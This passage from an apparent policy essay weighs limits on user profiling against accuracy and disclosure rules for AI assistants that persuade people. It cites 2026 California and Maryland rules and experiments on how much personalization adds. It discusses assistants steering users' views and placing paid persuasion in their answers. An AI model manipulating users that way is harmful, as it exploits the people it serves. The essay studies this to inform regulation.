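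Some state rules that took effect in 2026 address profiling but leave large gaps. California's regulations on automated decisions came into force in January, with a later deadline for compliance. They cover significant decisions, but advertising does not count as one. Maryland's privacy law, which has applied to companies' handling of data since April, lets them collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested. Its definition of sensitive data includes health and religion but not political opinions.

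None of these laws limits how much a profile may add to an assistant's power to persuade. An audit could find a gain of several percentage points without showing that the company had broken any of them.

### Whether to regulate something else

The strongest objection to concentrating on profiles is that personalization contributed only about a twentieth of a conversation's effect in the UK political experiments. A perfectly enforced ban on profiles would have left the rest in place. Telling the model to use facts and evidence increased persuasion much more, and no privacy law would prevent that. Regulators who made companies delete their users' profiles might believe they had dealt with AI persuasion when they had barely reduced it.

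Accuracy rules may do more in some cases. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and remained good at debunking them. Rules about who may instruct an assistant to persuade, and whether users must know about it, would also cover conversations that aren't personalized. Since warnings seem to do little, keeping paid persuasion out of an assistant's answers looks more promising than disclosing it.

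Defenders of limits on profiling can reply that these results come from single conversations about politics with models that had only a short profile of the user. The results provide little evidence about what an assistant could gain from years of chats and emails when selling something, particularly if it can see what each user buys and learn from it. Profiles also help a persuader decide whom to approach, which wasn't counted as personalization in the UK experiments. Generic persuasion is also easier to scrutinize, because a misleading argument is more likely to reach someone who can refute it if an assistant gives it to everyone than if it gives it only to the people most likely to believe it.

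The objection is convincing about priorities. If a government could adopt only one rule, keeping paid persuasion out of answers would probably protect users more than any limit on memory. But adopting one rule doesn't take resources from the other, and users would lose little from a ban on using memory for advertising. They would lose much more from broader limits on what assistants may remember, and the case for those limits depends on evidence that only an audit with real, long-term profiles could provide.
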